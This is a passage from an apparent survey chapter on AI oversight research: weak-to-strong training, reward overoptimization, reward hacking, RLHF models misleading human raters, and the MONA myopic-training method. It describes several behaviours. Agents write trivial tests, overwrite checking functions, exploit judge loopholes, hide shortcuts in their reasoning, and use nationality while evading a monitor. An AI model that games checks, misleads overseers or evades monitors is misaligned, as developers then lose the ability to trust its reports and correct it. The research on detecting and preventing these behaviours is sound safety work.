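Burns and colleagues explain the successes by saying that the supervisor doesn't need to teach the student anything new. The labels only have to indicate which part of the student's existing knowledge to use. The supervisor's mistakes make this less clear, but a student that already represents, say, positive and negative sentiment clearly will learn to use that distinction more easily than the supervisor's peculiar approximation to it.

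The students still learned some of the mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, they often did best partway through training, then got worse as they fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. The Gemma student in the household tasks also peaked early, then declined towards its teacher's level. To counter this, Burns and colleagues changed the training objective to also reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label. On the language tasks this raised recovery to nearly 80%, largely because the student stopped agreeing with its supervisor where the supervisor was wrong. Larger students also reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although the training encouraged all of them to copy.

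Later theory gives some support to this picture. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error that depend on the quality of the weak supervisor, including whether its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns against training too long on the weak labels. For one measure of error, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree, and a student that always agrees with its supervisor gains nothing.

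Burns and colleagues give two reasons to expect worse results with human overseers. First, GPT-4 was not particularly likely to have learned how GPT-2 goes wrong, but a future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will have learned human mistakes well, so copying them may be as easy as learning the truth. Second, GPT-4's training text already contained human-level work on these tasks, so the labels only had to bring out something it had seen. Nobody can supply similar examples of work beyond human ability.

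### Learning from the cases the overseer gets right

An overseer's mistakes tend to cluster in hard cases, which suggests asking for judgements only on easy ones. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), using MATH problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on people's judgements of problems from the three easier levels, then used these models to grade solutions to problems from the two hardest. The reward models generalized to the hard problems better than models trained to write solutions did. With supervision on easy problems only, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on such ratings reached 34.0% on MATH-500, and a 34-billion-parameter one that chose among 1,024 attempts reached 52.5%.

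The Qwen researchers saw something similar a year later, when a reward model trained on people's marks on MATH solutions learned to find mistakes in solutions to olympiad problems. In both cases the harder problems needed the same kinds of steps as the easier ones, which probably helped. Someone who can check short proofs may well be able to train a grader that can check long ones. It is less clear that this would work for the particle accelerator, where the overseer lacks the concepts and has no easy version of the problem to judge.

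*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), goes further and removes outside labels altogether. The method searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable, meaning it should be able to predict each label from all the others. The labels also shouldn't contradict each other, as they would if two different answers to one sum were both marked correct. The researchers then train the model on these labels. On tests of truthfulness, mathematical correctness and helpfulness, this matched training on the benchmarks' correct labels and beat training on labels from crowd workers. Without an overseer, the model has no overseer's mistakes to copy, but the method only brings out ideas that are already prominent in the model. It failed when the researchers wanted the model to favour poems that mention the sun, an arbitrary preference that the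 model had no way to guess. Such preferences are part of what people mean by an overseer's values, so an agent can't do without an overseer entirely.

Using an agent's own opinion as a reward during reinforcement learning is riskier, though rewarding its majority answer works surprisingly well at first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. This is because when the majority answer is wrong, most of the other attempts are usually wrong in different ways, so it is correct not to reward them. Training this way raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics contest from 12.9% to 40.2%.

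Majority voting breaks down over longer runs, as it did in *ScalePRM*. In another experiment, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found that majority voting helped only models with extra mathematical training. A little outside checking helps a lot. One experiment accepted a majority answer only if the model could also prove it in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Three models trained this way did about as well as they did when trained with a true answer key (35.40% compared with 35.56% in one case).

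### True quality rises, then falls

The errors described so far lower the quality of what an agent learns, but the agent does not make them more frequent. That changes once it can raise its rating by triggering them. Suppose that each answer's rating is its true quality plus an error, and that both follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Among answers rated 4, the average quality is 2 and the average error is also 2. Choosing the highest-rated answer therefore selects for overrated answers as well as good ones, even though the overseer is right on average.

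In this simple example, the quality of the chosen answer still rises with its rating, but half as fast. Quality can instead fall if the overseer's errors are larger for unusual answers, which is likely because a reward model's training data contains few of them.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could know the true quality of every answer. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and gave the agent only the smaller models' scores. As the agent optimised harder, those scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

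The curve had a simple shape. Let $d$ measure how far optimisation has moved the agent from its original behaviour. (Technically, it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions of answers.) When the agent picks the highest-rated of $n$ answers, the true gain is approximately

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how well the ratings track quality at first, and $\beta$ how quickly they stop doing so. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and returns to zero when $d = 5$. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, let the agent improve further before the decline, so a better overseer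 delays it. A developer who watches only the agent's ratings won't see when the decline starts.

### Which mistakes an agent finds

Egashira and colleagues give the clearest account of when this happens. In their arithmetic task, they made the checking program pass any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the agent learned to open with it but still did the sums, and its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. Once every answer passed, training no longer rewarded it for getting more sums right. When the word was "python", the agent began writing computer code and then inventing the code's output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%.

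They explain the difference by how well the answers containing a trigger score under true marking. Writing $S_w$ for the answers that contain trigger $w$, and $A^*(y)$ for how much better answer $y$ truly does than the other attempts at the same problem, they calculate the average

$$C(w) = \frac{1}{|S_w|}\sum_{y \in S_w} A^*(y).$$

If $C(w)$ is positive, good answers tend to contain the trigger, so it spreads along with them and the agent stops improving. If $C(w)$ is negative, a trigger that is common at the start makes the agent worse, but a rare one usually disappears because the agent finds something better to do before it discovers the loophole.

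The overall error rate predicts much less. In another version, the checker passed any answer close enough to the right one, and the agent's progress stalled. A stricter checker, which accepted only near misses that were too high or only those that were too low, made fewer mistakes at the start. But the agents finished worse, apparently because they learned from it to overestimate or underestimate.

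Wrongly rejecting good answers is safer than wrongly accepting bad ones. A checker that refused every answer in English at first rejected almost everything, but the Qwen model switched to Chinese and learned the arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, got past the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words. But an agent can work around a rejection only if some version of the answer is acceptable. If the overseer rejects everything good in some area, as Go professionals might reject every move like Move 37, the agent learns nothing there, and there is no visible sign of a problem.

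With a perfect checker at every tenth training step, learning that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required the checker at every second step. Even then, the agents mostly kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

These loopholes were artificial, but ordinary overseers have them too. Language models acting as judges sometimes approve an answer that consists of a single colon or a phrase such as "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the agent's outputs turned into that phrase. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge had approved. Retraining the judge on the loopholes stopped these collapses, but a fresh search found new tokens that made the judge accept wrong answers between 9% and 31% of the time.

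An agent too weak to produce the trigger can't exploit the loophole, and some Llama models resisted hacking even after training on examples of it. In one case, tests that let bad programs through raised the training reward by 8.4 points without noticeably changing how well the agent programmed. But a stronger agent can produce more kinds of answers, so it has more ways to find the overseer's mistakes. Outside training, one language model acting as a checker caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

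Harmful errors can also become more common during training even when no single trick causes them. In an experiment with medical questions, a judge had a list of criteria for a good answer and ticked those it thought the answer met. With a weak judge, the share of newly ticked criteria that the answer didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. This share showed no such trend with a strong judge.

### People who approved of wrong answers

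An agent that exploits a reward model's mistakes often produces something its overseer would reject on sight, such as an empty answer. People would notice that and fix the reward model. An agent that exploits the overseer's own mistakes is harder to fix, because the overseer approves of the results.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train assistants on people's ratings. The researchers trained language models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, using rewards meant to reflect human approval. They then gave people three minutes to judge whether an answer to a question was correct, and ten minutes to judge a program.

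After training, the models' answers won more approval from people but were no more accurate. Training against the overseers' judgement raised the rate at which people passed wrong answers, $f$ in the false-pass formula, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but on the reading questions they became better at defending wrong answers, using selected or invented evidence and consistent but fallacious arguments. On the programming problems, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed more thorough ones.

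The time limits matter, since a person with a whole afternoon would presumably have caught more of the errors. But few real overseers can spend hours on each decision, as Christiano imagined Hugh doing, and for hard enough work even hours won't be enough.

Google reported a related result about a model's written reasoning in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't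 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

The proof that an agent choosing by its overseer's ratings loses at most $2e$ per step assumes that every rating is within $e$ of the truth, including ratings of actions nobody has tried yet. The overseer's typical error may be a fair estimate of $e$ if the agent barely optimises, but if it optimises hard, $e$ has to cover the worst error among all the actions it can find, and a more capable agent can find more actions. So an agent trained on approval inherits its overseer's systematic errors, and strong optimisation enlarges them, because the agent learns to take the actions the overseer most overrates.

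## Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

An agent can exploit some of its overseer's mistakes with a single action, as the language models in Jiaxin Wen's experiment did when they wrote persuasive wrong answers. Other exploits take several steps. For example, a student who helps write an exam gains nothing right away by proposing easy questions, but scores higher when taking the exam later.

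Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call these single-step and multi-step reward hacking. They define a multi-step hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment, so a chatbot's whole reply can count as one step. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating is therefore hacking in a single step.

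The researchers consider multi-step hacks more dangerous than single-step ones. A longer plan gives an agent more ways to undermine its own evaluation, and the early steps can lead to situations unlike any the overseer has seen, where ratings are least reliable. Developers can also limit the harm from a single-step hack by choosing how much an agent may do in one step. So the researchers designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that removes the incentive for multi-step hacks even if the overseer can't recognise them.

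### The method and its incentives

At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, an ordinary reinforcement learner chooses

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]\Big),$$

where $r_{i+1}$ is the reward at the next step, and so on up to the last step. The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the total reward the agent expects afterwards, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the second term with a forecast from the overseer:

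$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r_I(s_i,a) + r_A(s_i,a)\right).$$

Here $r_I$ is the immediate reward, and $r_A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Without $r_I$, this is Christiano's rule for an approval-directed agent. Developers can split each recorded attempt into one-step attempts, add $r_A$ to each reward, and train as usual.

As in all myopic training, the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer. Training chatbots on people's ratings is already similar to MONA, since raters mostly judge one reply at a time. The choice between MONA and ordinary training matters more for agents that take many steps towards a measurable result.

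Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives this creates, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. For an ordinary agent, such chains run through every later situation and reward, but for a MONA agent they run only through the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the current approval.

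The agent can therefore still gain by convincing the overseer that a bad action is good. But it gains nothing by setting up a trick that would only increase its approval later, even if it knows how to.

The difference matters when developers train an agent against a monitor. Suppose an agent learning to make money online starts sending malware, and a program scans its messages for it. An ordinary agent earns more if the malware gets past the scanner, so training may teach it to disguise the malware rather than stop sending it. A MONA agent gets no credit for the eventual profit, and disguising the malware doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

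### Coding and loan decisions

Two of the three experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards, one for each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward for the second.

In the coding task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini rated the tests for correctness but, by design, not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The task stands in for work such as research, where developers may have to rely on an agent to help define what counts as success. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told the agent that it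 was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

They ran each method ten times. Ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but its programs did worse on held-out tests that the agent hadn't written. In one problem, after about 500 training steps, the agents had to write a program that sorts a list. The MONA agent's program sorted the list, while the ordinary agent's program returned it unchanged. The ordinary agent had written the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The test was correct, so the rater had nothing to object to.

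An example with made-up numbers shows why. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program, so suppose that thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.09, and that the agent's programs pass 70% of thorough tests and all of the easy ones. The ordinary agent averages a total reward of 0.79 with thorough tests and 1.09 with easy ones, so it learns to write easy tests. The MONA agent's reward for writing tests is 0.09 either way, so it has no incentive to make them easy.

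The agent therefore has no reason to prefer easy tests to thorough ones, or the reverse. It probably wrote reasonable tests because Gemini already tended to do so before training. The overseer knew nothing about coverage and gave no guidance on it, but this did little harm because training didn't change the agent's existing habits. An agent with worse habits would presumably have needed an overseer who understood coverage.

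In the loan task, the agent summarised an invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

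Over five runs of each method, MONA reached about the best score possible without the forbidden information. Ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor almost never flagged its agents. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' results became much worse, while the MONA agents' results hardly changed. So the ordinary agents had been using nationality without the monitor detecting it. In both tasks, a developer who looked only at the rewards and the monitor's reports would have chosen the wrong agent.

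In April 2025, Farquhar and colleagues revised the paper and reported that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's score in one loan experiment, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think Gemini was reluctant to mention it even before this training, and that this reluctance shaped what the agent tried. In the Gemini 4 training run that Google described in October 2026, a penalty on the written reasoning did make the model hide more of its shortcuts. The loan result suggests that an agent may hide its reasons even without such a penalty.

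The revision also examines whether the loan hack took more than one step. The researchers had a copy of Gemini without this training make the decisions from the agents' summaries. Early in training, the ordinary agent did only slightly better than the copy, so it was mainly exploiting the way Gemini already reacted to summaries. Later its advantage grew, which means it had learned to write summaries that it could use better than the copy could, so the hack became multi-step only during training.

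Another experiment, in an appendix to the revision, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. MONA can't show an advantage on a task where ordinary training doesn't find the hack. The agents may have needed a better learning setup to find it.

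### Varying the horizon and the forecast

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. The designers could vary how far ahead the agent planned, from one step, which is MONA, to all 50 steps, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every box in the hole and lost 0.01 per step, but the designers wanted it to push in only one box. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both.

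Approval was based on how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each situation. With this perfect forecast, the one-step agent did the task properly. As the horizon grew, agents became more likely to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the forecast. As the forecast got worse, the one-step agent failed more often, and an agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without hacking, but only because they knew what the hack was.

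They also tried removing approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with a very inaccurate forecast. The forecasts came from a fixed table, so errors persisted instead of averaging out over many ratings. An overseer who forecasts badly enough can therefore cause more hacking than one who makes no forecasts.

Other versions of the experiment tested the explanation. In one, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the agent out of this habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task, so MONA doesn't work merely by keeping agents from discovering the hack. In another, blocking the camera took up to three boxes. The more boxes the agent needed, the further ahead it could plan before it started hacking. This suggests that a moderately longer horizon can be safe when hacks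 are complicated, but developers usually won't know how complicated the simplest hack is.

A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more effective, either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, because 1 is more than −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, which turns out much worse. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again.

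The same example shows why MONA can't guarantee that an agent will avoid reward hacks. If the 100 on the upper path came from a hack, the one-step agent would reach it by accident, because the first step happened to look good. The researchers think this is unlikely with real hacks, which are hard to find without planning, but they couldn't prove it never happens.

### Why real outcomes bring the hacking back

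An overseer might judge an action better by observing what it leads to than by guessing. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result served as approval for the summary. The agent was still myopic, and it couldn't coordinate with its later decision because the frozen copy made that decision.

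The hacking came back when the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, though no one intended this. The summaries earned high approval because they produced decisions that matched the biased data. The overseer approved them without knowing why they worked, because approval depended only on whether they did.

When approval is based on a forecast, an action has to seem like a good idea to the overseer. If the overseer can't see any benefit in a certain way of writing a summary, the agent gets no credit for it. This rules out both good and bad strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, whereas outcome-based approval allows both.

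This also limits the usefulness of the policy improvement theorem, which guarantees only that an agent choosing by $Q_H$ scores at least as well as Hugh. If the score has a loophole, the agent may score higher by leading Hugh into it, so the theorem can hold without the agent's work being any better.

### Six ways to construct approval

Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways for an overseer to construct approval, ordered roughly from the safest and most restrictive to the least safe. They generally expect measured rewards to be higher when approval depends more on outcomes, with some of those rewards coming from hacks.

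1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action if it would help.

2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does. The researchers used this construction in their main experiments with language models.

3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This allows cleverer plans, but the forecaster may understand something the overseer doesn't. Traders betting on loan decisions might notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing it was there.

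4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result. This rules out hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. It doesn't rule out hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing unknowingly, as happened with the frozen model in the loan task.

5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the result. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

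6. The overseer lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates approval from the final reward exactly as ordinary training would. The method is then ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

Several methods from earlier sections fit on this scale. Ross and Bagnell's method, in which an expert finishes the agent's runs, is an example of the fourth construction. So is using a language model to label steps by finishing mathematical solutions.

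In the first three constructions, approval depends on someone's judgement of the action, but only the first two require the overseer to understand why the action is good. Farquhar and colleagues mention that, before judging, the overseer can let the agent explain its action or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences, as long as nobody carries out the action to see what happens. But letting the agent explain itself makes single-step hacking more likely, because the agent can win approval with a persuasive explanation of a bad action.

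The researchers were willing to relax the rule slightly for an agent that uses a computer. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu link. In an online discussion of the method, they recommended showing the overseer the page that opens after each click, because this seemed safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. Even without seeing that page, the overseer could correct the error by approving a click on the back button, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless.

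### A learned overseer in the same grid

The paper left it to others to test the scale in practice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began testing it on the box-pushing grid. Heath first confirmed the original comparison using data Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

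The 99.9% relied on a perfect forecast that no real overseer could calculate. Heath replaced that forecast with a learned one, using two simple models trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little opportunity to block the camera and push in two. This agent trained on only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and that longer training might produce either a competent agent or one that hacks. Most of Heath's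 results also come from single runs.

Another problem is that the overseer's models learned from examples that identified which behaviour was hacking, so the overseer already had information that MONA is supposed to make unnecessary. A harder test would use an overseer that had no information about the camera trick and could only judge whether each push seemed useful. Heath's experiment still shows that an agent can lose nearly all of its competence when learned approval replaces perfect approval, at least with so little training.

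### What MONA leaves unsolved, and what developers do instead

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In some of Farquhar and colleagues' runs on the coding task, the agent wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Such programs are long, so the length penalty in the final reward removed the advantage of writing them. In *Steering RL Training*, the small language model Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that checked its solutions. It learned this in every observed training run, after 80 to 100 steps, and did it in 79% of cases in the evaluation. The whole hack fits into one answer, so a one-step agent has as much incentive to use it as any other agent.

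Developers can shorten the steps until the overseer can judge each one accurately, but more capable agents may need shorter steps. A very capable agent might do serious harm in a step that looks small. Nobody knows how short its steps would need to be, and the overseer has to make more judgements when steps are shorter.

An agent might also pursue multi-step hacks to serve its own goals. MONA removes the reward for planning them, but training doesn't fully determine an agent's goals. Alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an agent with myopic training could still learn to plan towards goals. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern. They imagine an agent that thinks about its goals and takes a single action that commits it to pursuing them later.

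MONA also limits an agent's ability, because an agent that relies on its overseer's foresight won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate.

For these reasons, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025. They advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct the reward whenever it occurred, an approach they call patching. Patching works if someone notices the hack, can correct it without breaking the agent and can replace the agent before it does serious harm. The researchers thought these conditions held at the time but might not for much more capable systems. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

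Developers seem to have acted in line with the general advice, though they may not have read it. Heath's small experiment is the only later test of MONA that is easy to find, and no company appears to have announced using the method for a major model. Reward hacking has since become a practical problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites reports from leading laboratories that it can emerge when training production models. It also cites evidence that penalising an agent when a monitor flags its behaviour can make the agent either more honest or better at evading the monitor.

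*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes patching in detail. Before training, the developers used agents to search for hacks in the training tasks and then repaired the tasks. During training, they regularly audited attempts at the tasks for new shortcuts, and an automatic grader set the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but that figure excludes hacks that neither the auditors nor the grader recognised, which are the ones MONA was designed to prevent.

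## How much ability is lost when the overseer must do the foreseeing

An agent trained on approval learns only strategies whose value its overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation of MONA, and expect such an agent to earn less measured reward than an ordinary one "almost by definition". Critics think the loss of ability would be much greater, perhaps so great that the agent could do nothing important. These critics have different failings of the overseer in mind, so a good answer to one may not answer another.

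### Who predicts the consequences

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that approval moves the hardest part of the work from the agent to the overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the agent works out which of its actions led to it. An overseer who gives approval has to understand in advance every mechanism the agent is supposed to use.

Suppose an agent sends an email. An overseer giving approval must decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. An overseer giving ordinary rewards can score it zero, wait for the reply, and reward the agent if the reply is useful. Training then passes some of the credit back to the email. Ngo concluded that an overseer giving approval would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin, and that training AlphaGo on approval would have delayed it by years or decades.

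This argument is about foresight, since the overseer understands the email and will recognise a useful reply. Ngo granted that it has less force for decades-long plans, because nobody can wait to see how they turn out, so someone has to predict their effects under either kind of training. It also has less force for agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories.

Rohin Shah, later a co-author of *MONA*, replied that developers can't yet trust an agent to choose actions by what people would call good, so people have to make the long-run predictions, with whatever help the agent can give. Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole attempt before rating each action. Ngo answered that this brings back the incentive that approval was meant to remove. If ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking the final situation is wonderful, they will all be rated highly.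 Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over ten steps shouldn't let the agent take ten steps before rating them. The loan experiment, in which hacking came back when approval depended on outcomes, supports Ngo.

### Turning approval into a reward

Ngo also argued that short-sighted training has no special safety, because any approval function can be turned into a reward that makes a far-sighted agent behave in the same way. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. The equivalent reward is

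$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

The formula subtracts the best rating available at the next step, discounted by $\gamma$. An agent that takes the best next action earns that amount back, so its total equals the original rating.

The student helps write an exam and then sits it. The tutor rates fair questions 0.8 and easy questions 0.6. The student's best answers would earn 0.5 on the fair exam and 0.9 on the easy one. $\gamma$ is 1, and the reward for the answers is their rating because nothing follows the exam.

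| Questions | Rating of questions | Rating of answers | Sum of ratings | Converted reward for questions | Total converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

A myopic student proposes fair questions, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. A student who plans ahead to maximise the sum of the ratings proposes easy ones. With the converted rewards, the student who plans ahead also proposes fair questions, because the totals match the tutor's ratings of the questions.

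So a short horizon isn't the only way to get this behaviour. But nobody could calculate the reward without already having the approval function, because the conversion requires the tutor's ratings of every possible answer. Shah saw no reason to convert it. The agent can already see from the ratings which actions were good, and after the conversion it has to work that out again. Another participant in the discussion objected that the same argument applies to an agent that gives every action a random score and takes the one with the highest. Some reward makes that behaviour optimal too, but this doesn't show that the agent will seek power. To find out whether approval is safe, one has to look at how the overseer arrives at the ratings.

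Ngo claimed the equivalence only for training that the agent can't interfere with. If an agent could tamper with the ratings at a later step, far-sighted training would teach it to steer towards that step, while myopic training mostly wouldn't.

### Whether people approve better than they reward

Shah's main defence of approval was that small errors in it are unlikely to incentivise catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in a reward can. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action wouldn't have approved of the circling.

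Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If it gets a reward for each berry, it has a reason to gain power and resources, because they help it collect more. An overseer who approves of whatever seems likely to produce more berries will approve of gaining power too. Shah thought the overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo answered that an overseer who could notice this could also penalise it through an ordinary reward signal.

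That left the question of whether people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards. Shah thought they are, because people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb without predicting consequences. Most people, for example, reject killing one person to give organs to five others, probably without calculating the results first. Ngo thought approval comes naturally when it is clear what the agent should do, but that when an agent is meant to find new strategies, nobody knows the value of its actions in advance, and a good result is much easier to recognise.

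Ngo also doubted that an overseer could see far enough ahead to train a capable agent without becoming open to manipulation. To approve nuts and bolts months before a rocket needs them, the overseer would have to predict the agent's later work in great detail. If the agent were writing a novel, an overseer who predicted its later paragraphs that closely would read any propaganda in them and might be swayed by it. The argument assumes that overseers forecast by reproducing the agent's future output. Engineers often approve parts from drawings and specifications without imagining every later step, so it seems weaker for rockets than for novels.

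Shah had in mind an overseer that is more capable than the agent but too slow to do the agent's job. Such an agent could be better than any human, and could find strategies its overseer hadn't thought of, provided the overseer would have found them eventually. If the agent were stronger than its overseer, Shah conceded, developers would be relying on it to generalise from cases the overseer can judge to cases the overseer can't. Shah saw little reason to expect myopic training to generalise better than ordinary training. The defence therefore covers only agents weaker than their overseers, and it works only if developers can keep making overseers more capable.

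### One useful proposal among many

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes overseers who lack knowledge of the present as well as the future. An agent that has been designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The question might be excellent, but an overseer who hasn't worked on the project can't tell.

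Byrnes imagines an agent that cares only about the rating of its next step, not about the aircraft. He thinks that for this agent to reliably ask the useful question, the overseer must be able to pick it out from 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar proposals that would achieve nothing, not just confirm that it is sensible.

The false-pass formula from the discussion of choosing among many attempts shows how accurate the overseer must be. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is useful, and the overseer approves 90% of useful proposals and 1% of useless ones. Only about 8% of the approved proposals will be useful. To raise that to 90%, the overseer would have to approve no more than about one in every 10,000 useless proposals. The overseer could learn more about the project first, but Byrnes expects that would require redoing a substantial part of it. Without doing so, he expects the project to go much worse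 than if the overseer had done it personally.

He thinks an agent would find it especially hard to gather information. Suppose it is designing a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, and proposes to buy the official laser safety standard for $225, saying it isn't certain how to calculate the legal limit for some kinds of pulse. The overseer can't tell whether the agent is uncertain or already knows the answer from other reading. The overseer's own uncertainty is a poor guide to the agent's, because the two have learned different things. Training therefore rewards purchases that appear to settle a doubt, whether or not the agent has that doubt.

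These are mainly problems of judging. The overseer lacks facts about the current state of the project and the agent, and a better forecast wouldn't supply them.

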